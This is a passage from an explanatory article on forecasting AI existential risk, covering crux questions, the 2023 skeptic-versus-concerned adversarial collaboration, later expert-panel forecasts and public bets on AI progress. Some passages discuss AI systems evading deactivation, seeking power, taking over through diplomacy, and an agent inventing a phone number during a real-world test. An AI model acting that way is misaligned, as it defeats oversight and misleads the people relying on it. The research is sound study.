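Another pair, Riley and Claire, considered whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. Riley, who was in the concerned group, put the risk at 30% and gave this event a 20% chance. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the event happened and rise to 33.8% if it didn't. The question therefore had 2.4% of Riley's maximum VOI, which made it one of the more informative questions for the concerned group.

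Claire, a skeptic, put the risk at one in a billion whatever the researchers said, and gave the event a 1% chance. The compromise chance is 4.8%, so the most likely result by far is that Riley becomes slightly more worried and Claire's estimate stays the same. VOD is negative, and the pair's disagreement should grow by about 10%.

Yael and Riley each thought their event was more likely than the skeptics, Blake and Claire, did. Yael's event was a sign of danger, so if it didn't happen, she would move closer to Blake's view. Riley's was a sign of safety, so if it didn't happen, Riley would move further from Claire's. When only the concerned person changes their mind, a question tends to narrow the gap if that person expects more bad news than the skeptic does, and to widen it if they expect more good news.

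A large difference between the camps' forecasts doesn't make a question a good crux. The camps' forecasts differed most on the US testing rule, but that question had a median VOI of zero in both groups and a VOD of almost exactly zero for the median pair.

A question can be a good crux even if the two camps give it the same forecast. Their forecasts matched on the question about a theoretical solution to alignment, but it scored 1.5% of maximum VOI for the median concerned participant, among the highest scores in that group.

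Two coherent people who agree on how likely an event is can each learn a lot from it, but they cannot expect it to bring them closer together. By the coherence rule, neither expects their estimate of the risk to rise or fall on average, so the expected difference between their estimates equals the current difference. Because of the shape of the logarithmic measure, any variation around that average can only add to the expected disagreement, so VOD is zero or negative.

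Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each camp should expect the other to learn, by combining one camp's probability of an event with the other camp's conditional forecasts. On the self-replication question, the skeptics' median VOI becomes about 120 times larger when it is calculated with the concerned group's probability. The skeptics scored low on that question mostly because they thought the event was unlikely. Many of them would have taken it seriously if it happened.

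### Building chains of questions with experts

A measure can rank questions, but someone still has to think of good ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews could produce better questions than public forecasting platforms. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. This is narrower than existential catastrophe in the 2023 study, which also included an unrecoverable collapse.

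Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first estimated the risk of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events by an early date, usually 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee chose one event, described it in more detail, and said what the risk would be if it happened. They repeated these steps for a later date, such as 2050, and a third, such as 2070, building a path of increasingly strong warning signs. The result is a conditional tree, a branching diagram in which each answer changes the chance of later events and finally the risk of extinction.

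The interviewers later regretted not asking how likely each event was. Without those probabilities, the interviews alone could not show which questions had high VOI. Interviewees also tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, although a less dramatic but more likely event can have higher VOI.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution rules, sometimes changing a threshold so that the answer would not be almost certain in advance. They recruited eight skeptical forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, who had all taken part in the 2023 study and put the risk of extinction below 1%. The forecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick forecasts to help choose a shortlist. The eight then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They eventually gave detailed forecasts on 13 questions from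 the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from Manifold and Metaculus, another public forecasting platform.

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions resolving by about 2030, interview questions scored nine times as high as platform questions on average, a statistically significant difference. Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they scored eleven times as high on average, but that difference was not significant.

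The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and people would fail to respond effectively. It averaged 6.3% of maximum VOI. The best platform question, which scored 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence.

The comparison favored the interview questions. The researchers offered interviewees $1,000 for one of the most valuable questions, then filtered the questions partly by VOI. They chose the platform questions mainly by how many people had forecast them, and people may forecast a question because they care about the answer for its own sake. But as a check, the researchers included in the shortlist two questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the interview set. One outscored eight of the ten platform questions and the other outscored three, so filtering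 probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

Respondents also disagreed much more than the averages show. One forecaster who rates a question very highly can raise the average of eight people considerably, and for every question, at least one respondent would learn little or nothing from the answer. The 2023 study mostly reported medians, so its scores are not directly comparable with these.

The size of the advantage is known only for skeptics, because concerned experts did not rate the full set of platform questions. Eleven of those experts forecast random subsets of the shortlist, and their preferences differed from the superforecasters'. A question about AI making purchases autonomously came last among the superforecasters' eight questions for 2030 but second among the experts' seven. Both groups' top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from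 voting, moving freely or using their money.

The interview questions also covered different topics from the platform questions. Harm caused by AI accounted for 20% of the topics in the interview questions, compared with 7% in a larger collection from the platforms, and alignment accounted for 20%, compared with 12%. A larger share of the platform questions were about the acceleration of AI, where two people can make the same forecast and still disagree about the danger. Since August 2024, the public has been able to forecast ten questions from the project in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

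### Inconsistent answers and overlapping cruxes

Conditional forecasts are hard to make, especially when the probabilities are small. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1% and says that some event would raise it to 1%. The question is worth 1.8% of maximum VOI if the skeptic gives the event a 1% chance, and 3.8% if the skeptic gives it a 2% chance. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, even after an hour's thought, but the difference can move a question far up the ranking.

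In their detailed survey, McCaslin and colleagues used software to check each answer against the coherence rule and prompt forecasters to revise any that broke it. This catches impossible combinations of numbers, but coherent guesses can still be wrong. A conditional forecast is also a prediction of the forecaster's own future opinion, and people may react differently than they expected if the event involves details they had not imagined. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

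Cruxes also overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the 2023 study did not measure how closely its questions were correlated. If evaluators find that AI models seek power, for example, AI is probably also more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI without help. We can't add up the scores of separate questions, because two questions worth 5% each are worth only 5% together if they always have the same answer.

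Two questions can also be more informative together than separately. A skeptic might worry only slightly if AI caused large-scale deaths but governments responded well, and a weak government response might mean little to them if AI had harmed nobody.

The correct method is to ask how much the second answer would add once the first is known. McCaslin and colleagues tried this with four of the superforecasters' top questions. Each superforecaster estimated the chance of each of the 16 combinations of answers, and the risk of extinction if that combination occurred. The number of combinations doubles with each added question, so ten questions would have 1,024.

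## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to work out why. The study was partly meant to test the complaint that participants in the 2022 tournament had not engaged closely enough to change each other's minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024. They considered four explanations for the disagreement: the camps did not understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different worldviews that go beyond AI.

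*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) is the peer-reviewed version, published in *Risk Analysis*. It is 17 pages long, while the 2024 report is more than 90. Harrison Durland and Otto Kuusela joined as authors, and Rose Hadshar is no longer listed. The subtitle now refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of its "potential and pitfalls". The full tables of forecasts are in the 2024 report.

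### Participants and method

The 11 skeptics had all taken part in the 2022 tournament and put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The researchers chose people who had explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with.

The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The study's organizers expected each of them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. To recruit them, the organizers first asked for recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and then searched more widely, including at research organizations such as Epoch AI.

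Because recruitment went through the funder's network, the concerned group probably represents one school of thought about AI risk. This may have affected which questions ranked highest, though it is not a serious problem for a study that needed people who could present the case for concern clearly. One of the concerned group's best cruxes was whether five named alignment researchers would change their minds, and someone equally worried about AI who has never read those researchers might not care. We also can't infer how far apart experts are in general from the gap between the camps, because the study's researchers picked people whose views were far apart.

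The project lasted eight weeks. Participants could spend three to ten hours a week on it, and the institute paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The research team moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when discussions became combative.

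Only the skeptics had extra preparation. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The study therefore tested the case for concern on skeptics more thoroughly than it tested skeptical arguments on the concerned participants.

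The researchers drew on about 250 ideas for cruxes to write 33 quick questions and four more detailed ones. Participants spent about ten minutes on each quick question and about an hour on each detailed one.

### How far the estimates moved

| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
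| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five skeptics raised theirs and four lowered them. A sixth skeptic's estimate also rose, but only to correct a typing error. The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

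Much of this movement came from events outside the project and had little to do with the other camp's arguments. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to this response. One went from 60% to 30%, citing a shift in public attitudes that made a slowdown in AI research more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt regulation that meaningfully reduced the risk.

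Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. The third had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". That person may have been just as worried as before, because the study did not count AI taking control as a catastrophe if billions of people survived.

### A narrow definition of catastrophe

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to this definition in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The study counted only extinction or unrecoverable collapse, which Greenblatt thought covered about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. By default, he expected the economy to grow enormously after a takeover and whoever was in power to keep some people alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems gain control of a powerful country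 through alliances and diplomacy and never find it useful to kill many people. Humanity permanently loses control of its future, but neither population nor output collapses.

Josh Rosenberg replied that the team had wanted a broader definition that included the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but had not found a satisfactory way to judge whether that had happened. The team's advisers from the concerned camp thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what worried them. Rosenberg also pointed to a separate question about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant put the probability at 32%, and the median skeptic at 1%.

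The skeptics' 1% is roughly ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, which suggests that they are optimistic partly because they expect small groups of people to survive. The gap between the camps is still large. But the question does not fully address Greenblatt's point, because AI could take over without killing 60% of humanity. Someone who thought a fairly peaceful takeover was likely could have given low answers to both questions and so looked like an optimist.

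### Whether the camps understood each other

At the end of the project, participants wrote the best arguments for each side. The skeptics argued that extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger rests on theory without real examples. They also expected people to make progress on controlling AI, and saw no good reason to assume it would want to harm large numbers of people. The concerned participants gave most of the same points when they summarized the skeptics' case.

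The concerned group's own arguments included the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, commercial pressure on developers to be careless, and instrumental convergence, the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The skeptics reproduced most of these too. One skeptic, Blake, writing as a concerned participant, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

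Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the camps disagreed because they had not understood each other. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants also said they were satisfied with the other camp, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. But some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood their arguments.

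Alex Lawsen, who had commented on a draft of the report, noticed that in the summaries, the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list. That argument was that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. It reverses the skeptics' own point that many things would have to go wrong. People who assume that humanity survives unless a long chain of events occurs will estimate a lower risk than people who assume the opposite. The skeptics could repeat the individual reasons for concern, but they may not have understood why the other side presumed danger from the start.

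Other commenters pointed out that the researchers had selected the skeptics for their low estimates, so failing to persuade them was weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters in general. One of the two domain experts in the skeptical group replied that the result was still informative, because long discussion could have exposed flaws in their early thinking. The 2022 tournament gives this reply some support, because its organizers had not chosen superforecasters for their views on AI, and those superforecasters barely changed their estimates either.

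### Each camp's best questions for 2030

Different expectations about the next few years do not seem to explain the disagreement, because the camps' risk estimates stayed far apart on every question for 2030 even when both assumed that the same event had happened. A theoretical solution to alignment would reassure the concerned group more than any other event in the study, but the group's median estimate would still be 20 times the skeptics'.

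The camps also agreed on some questions about what AI would be able to do. The median skeptic gave AI a 70% chance of reaching the study's threshold for coding, and the median concerned participant gave it 65%. The median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems, compared with 10% for the median concerned participant.

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by their median value of information (VOI). The table gives the top questions for each camp. The last two columns show the median share of each person's maximum VOI.

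| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | VOI share: concerned | VOI share: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top questions for the concerned** | | | | |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
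| Theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| **Top questions for the skeptics** | | | | |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| AI autonomously and intentionally sways a democratic election | 2% | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 0.38% | 0.04% |
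| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 15% | 0.71% | 0.03% |

Each camp's top question was whether people who think like its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, although deference to peers could also play a part. These questions identify whose opinion would matter but not what would persuade those people, so they are less helpful than they look. They also matter little to the other camp. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said that such a change of mind would not affect their estimates at all. One skeptic, under the alias Gus, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they were not convincing now, a later change of mind should not matter much either.

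The remaining questions reflect what each camp saw as the main obstacle to catastrophe or to safety. Many skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, so a technology that could do it would worry them. The concerned group was more interested in whether anyone could solve alignment.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that, apart from the questions about peers, the camps' top cruxes do not overlap. This conclusion depends partly on the ranking method. The question about dangerous autonomous capabilities ranked eighth for the skeptics by median VOI, but it would rank second by median share of maximum VOI. With so few participants, many other differences in the rankings could be due to chance.

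Some events would alarm the skeptics much more than these rankings suggest. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two incidents by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise to 1.3%. The question about these incidents ranked low because the skeptics gave them only a 0.25% chance of happening.

The skeptics' low initial estimates also limited how much they could expect any question to change those estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

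### Popular topics that scored poorly

Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either camp. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year, after inflation, from 2023 to 2030. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the skeptics 10%, but more than half of each camp thought it had nothing to do with AI risk. Some noted that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. One participant said faster growth could be reassuring, because it would mean AI was well enough aligned to be useful, or worrying, because it would mean AI was more capable.

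The question about the proposed US rule on testing AI before deployment also scored zero. So did two others, which asked whether AI would write both published academic review articles and some of the most popular phone apps, and whether one US political party would care at least twice as much about AI as the other.

The last two questions were about instrumental convergence. Their low scores are surprising because both camps considered the idea important, but the wording probably explains them. One question asked whether at least four peer-reviewed examples of the behavior would exist. A concerned participant, under the alias Ume, thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another, Wesley, called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so much on who was judging. The other question asked whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other experts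 would endorse the idea. Participants could forecast that without learning much about AI itself.

Participants had only about ten minutes for each of these six questions, so the zeros show that these particular questions were poor cruxes. A better question about the economy or instrumental convergence might score higher.

### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the camps together was about METR, an organization that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. At the time it was called ARC Evals. The question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a project with similar aims would conclude that the most advanced AI models could:

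- devise effective strategies for replicating themselves autonomously;
- acquire resources effectively;
- successfully evade being deactivated when operating "in the wild".

The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that evaluators would reach this conclusion, and the median skeptic gave 1%. The camps made clearly different predictions. If evaluators do reach it, a forecaster at the concerned median scores log₂ (25 ÷ 1), or about 4.6 bits, higher than one at the skeptical median. If they do not, the skeptic scores log₂ (99 ÷ 75), or about 0.4 bits, higher.

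Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the risk estimates of Blake and Yael, the pair in the middle of the ranking, by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if AI were found to have the capabilities, but the skeptics thought this finding so unlikely that it adds little to the expected narrowing.

Pairs vary widely around the median. The question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting its quick and detailed versions together, and no other question was the best for more than seven. The answer should remove about 23% of the disagreement between Riley, a concerned participant who gave the finding a 55% chance, and Flint, a skeptic who gave it 1%. It would change nothing for many other pairs, and a few would probably disagree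 more.

These differences arose because the concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer. One, under the alias Zoe, said it would make them a bit less worried, because it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem. Others expected these effects to roughly cancel. The concerned participants' median estimate given a positive finding was 25%, the same as at the start of the study.

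All but one of the skeptics thought the capabilities would be dangerous. The exception, James, pointed out that a model could technically meet the conditions while barely having the abilities. He also expected people to strengthen their safeguards in response to such a finding.

The wording caused other problems. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on another forum argued that one part of the resolution rule was ambiguous. On the stricter reading, the reader argued, that part would be much harder to meet than the other conditions for a model designed to run on specialized hardware, and humans would need a team of engineers to do it. The concerned group's answers also seem sensitive to how the researchers asked. Its median forecast was 40% on the ten-minute version and 25% on the longer one, although the two were worded almost identically. Some of that drop may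 reflect more careful thought.

### Expectations for the next thousand years

The camps agreed much more about whether powerful AI would arrive than about what would follow. The median skeptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. A panel of economists was to judge whether it had arrived.

They also gave similar answers when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. These included AI causing human extinction, the human population falling by more than half, and people's average rating of their lives falling below 4 out of 10.

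| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the camps disagree partly about timing. One skeptic, James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, which fits that interpretation.

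But the agreement is weaker than the last row suggests. At least three quarters of the concerned group put the total above the skeptics' 30%. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, so their overall figure depends on how one asks the question. The two groups may also have had different harms in mind. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing extinction was 12%, and the skeptics' was 0.02%. But the skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group (4% versus 2%) to people misusing AI in a way that badly damaged well-being.

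The camps were furthest apart on when AI would take over from humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

The skeptics' date is puzzling because they expected powerful AI by 2100. In follow-up calls and written comments, they gave several reasons for the delay. Humans might still be needed for a long tail of important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI's physical abilities might take much longer to develop than its cognitive skills, and it would need them to gain power over resources. Society might also choose not to deploy powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

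Greenblatt criticized this question too, because it seems to include futures in which people willingly follow the advice of trustworthy AI or gradually become artificial themselves. Rosenberg agreed that the question was "highly imperfect", but thought the 405-year gap still showed that the camps saw the future very differently. He is probably right, though we can't tell how much of the gap comes from people picturing different events.

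Another long-term question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance and the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic's forecast was below every concerned participant's. In Alice and Bob's invented case, a question like this would have settled the argument, because they agreed about what such growth would mean. Among the real participants, however, ten thought it would raise the risk of existential catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Both groups were divided, and six of the 11 concerned participants would be reassured, often because such growth would suggest that people had found a way to control very capable AI.

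### Different starting assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues also thought the disagreement reflected more general habits of mind. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger.

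The camps' answers on alignment theory and dangerous capabilities fit this description, but they are all about AI. David Mathers, a forecaster who worked on the 2022 tournament, argued in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that we cannot call this a general difference in worldview until we know whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only on AI, it may just be making an exception for an idea it likes.

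Another commenter, Ted Sanders, suggested that the difference came from the positions themselves. Skeptics can simply point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while people who expect a break with the past need a longer argument to explain why it will happen. Mathers thought this was probably correct but didn't help the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He also thought it was a bad sign that careful people had spent many hours on this argument and remained unpersuaded.

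Lawsen gave less weight to the skeptics' verdict, arguing that superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several of the concerned participants had forecasting records as good or better. If so, a difference in short-range forecasting skill is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute also considered whether the two groups differed in personality. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. However, the participants took no personality test, and the skeptics' extra time partly reflects their extra reading. The institute has proposed studying whether the camps' different attitudes to theoretical arguments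 also appear in debates on other subjects, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately.

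## Forecasts and bets of 2025 and 2026: where the camps agree and where they part

The 2023 study had only 22 participants, who made their forecasts soon after GPT-4 came out. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts from a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It counts 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public on the panel, alongside computer scientists and people from industry.

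### Nearly equal medians on the expert panel

In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the length of the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. This measure, METR's time horizon, counts a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters.

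Both medians may turn out far too low. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panelists had expected the horizon to slightly more than double by the end of the year, but it doubled in under three weeks. If it finishes the year well above 3.5 hours, the two groups will have made almost the same mistake, and the result won't favor either one.

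The medians were further apart on most of the later milestones. The table's figures on harm and regulation come from the panel's next survey, in May and June, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% reliability by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
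| Year AI completes eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| AI event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year by which the US, UK or EU has an even chance of restricting an AI release | 2030 | 2030 | – |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

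Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

In both reports, the institute sorts forecasters into experts, superforecasters and the public, not by how dangerous they think AI is, and those groups are a poor substitute. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were much less worried about AI than the experts. In 2026, they expected faster progress than the experts and gave a higher chance of a deadly or very costly AI event, but more of them thought AI would be good for the country.

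Equal medians can also hide wide disagreement within each group. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Profession does not seem to explain the disagreement, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between professions.

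The institute could test whether concern about AI explains the differences in panelists' time-horizon forecasts, because it has also asked panelists how likely an AI catastrophe is to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Comparing the time-horizon forecasts of the panelists who gave the highest and lowest chances would repeat the tournament's comparison on 45 indicators, but with questions that are all about AI.

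The panelists' written reasons contain one disagreement about danger rather than speed. Optimists and pessimists both thought that rapid progress raises the risk because it gives society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

The question on government restrictions nearly resolved within days of the survey's close. On 12 June, the US government ordered that no foreign national have access to two of Anthropic's models. The order did not count because the question was about restricting a system's initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models.

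### What the authors of two opposed forecasts agreed on

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both from April 2025, make different forecasts, but their authors' joint statement is the clearest agreement between named rivals. *AI 2027*, whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts effects more like those of electricity or the internet.

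In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term. They were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who had brought the group together, then drafted the statement, and Kapoor and colleagues published it that November. They agreed that:

- by 2027 or 2028, AI could outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5;
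- at the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website;
- "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and cheaper, will probably not arrive before 2029;
- in early 2029, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not independently discover new science;
- nobody has solved alignment, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

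This list shows less agreement than it seems to. The first two items are only claims that something could happen, and the statement includes no probabilities for them. Two people can both call an event possible when one gives it a 20% chance and the other 80%.

The forecast about strong AGI may even hide a disagreement worth betting on. The *AI 2027* authors agreed to it "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, and his two co-authors' were 2033 and 2035. If one person gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and another gives it 2%, both can agree that it probably won't arrive by then. But if it does, the first person's log score will be log₂ (40 ÷ 2), or about 4.3 bits, higher than the second's. If it doesn't, the second person's will be about 0.7 bits higher.

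The two teams named an outcome that would separate their views. They agreed that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Kapoor and Narayanan have also acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves it. Both developments would come late in the *AI 2027* scenario.

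Benchmark results will come earlier but may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps interpret them differently. Kapoor and Narayanan think a system could outperform humans at fixing software bugs on a test and still not replace software engineers. *AI 2027* also describes a gap between scores and usefulness but treats it as smaller, and it uses some tests of research engineering as important evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research.

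The two teams said they were working on measures that would distinguish their two futures in advance, but they did not name any in the statement. Kapoor and Narayanan have since joined 15 other researchers in CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks. None of the *AI 2027* authors is on the list. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe the first test in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. An agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. It lost track of where the right login details were and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and a person had to step in once.

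That result fits both views. The agent completed a multi-step task outside a laboratory, but it made the kind of careless mistake that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to slow adoption. Tests like this would distinguish the views better if each side published its probability that the agent would finish without help before each run began.

### The growth bet of August 2026

Rivals have found it easier to disagree about economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that five people agreed on 15 and 16 August 2026 over whether AI will cause explosive growth in the United States. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. In total, the fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if its probability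 of winning is 60 ÷ (60 + 240), or 20%.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to one year before that quarter.

Under the peak rule, a rebound alone cannot win the bet. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a severe recession and recovers to 98 a year later. Output has grown by 15.3%, but people are still poorer than before the recession. To count under the rule, it would have to reach 115. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem in 2021, when he asked Christiano to exclude rebounds from a pandemic.

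The peak also rises with the economy, so several years of slow growth cannot win the bet. The fast-growth side needs output per person to grow by about 15% in a single year. At 2% a year, that much growth would take seven years, which is almost the length of the bet.

MacAskill asked for another rule, that the population figure count only humans. If official statistics counted AI systems as people, output per person could fall even as the economy boomed.

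The bet will settle as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, or in early 2034 if none do. It was still open in October 2026. It requires only one extraordinary year and ends more than a decade sooner than the offer Christiano made after 2021, which required four years in a row above 10% before 2045.

The odds are only a rough guide to what the five people believe. If Albanie and Cohen win, most people might be far richer and $100,000 might matter less to them, so they may put the chance well above 20%. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation but not for a general rise in wealth. Such a rise should matter less to MacAskill, because if he wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or existential risk.

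We could score these forecasts if we knew each person's probability. If, for example, the fast-growth side gave explosive growth a 30% chance and the other side gave it 5%, a year of explosive growth would favor the fast-growth side by 2.6 bits, and a year without it would favor the other side by about 0.44 bits.

The 2023 study found that people disagree about whether such growth would be good or bad news about AI risk, so MacAskill could win this bet without changing anyone's mind about the danger. If a sudden catastrophe came before any boom, nobody would be left to settle the bet, as with the bets that Christiano and Yudkowsky considered.

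### Bets that end in 2026 and 2027

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet on 30 December 2024. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

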